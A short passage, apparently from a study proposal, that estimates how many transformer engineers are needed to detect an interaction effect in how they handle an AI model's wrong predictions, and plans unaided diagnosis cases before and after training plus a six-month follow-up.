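Detecting an interaction takes many more participants than comparing two displays. The earlier estimate from the hydraulic experiment implies that detecting a 15-point difference between two displays requires about 190 decisions on wrong predictions per display. A 15-point interaction requires about 380 per condition because it combines the uncertainty of four conditions. If each engineer sees six wrong predictions in each condition, that means about 128 engineers. Few utilities have that many transformer specialists, so several would have to run the trial together. About 32 engineers would be enough to detect a 30-point interaction, but expecting one that large would be optimistic.

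Each engineer should also diagnose ten cases without the model before the training and ten after the main test. This would show whether any improvement came from better knowledge of transformers or from better judgement about the model. Buçinca and colleagues measured learning only within a single session, so the organisers should test the engineers again six months later, with new unaided cases and some new cases where the model is wrong.
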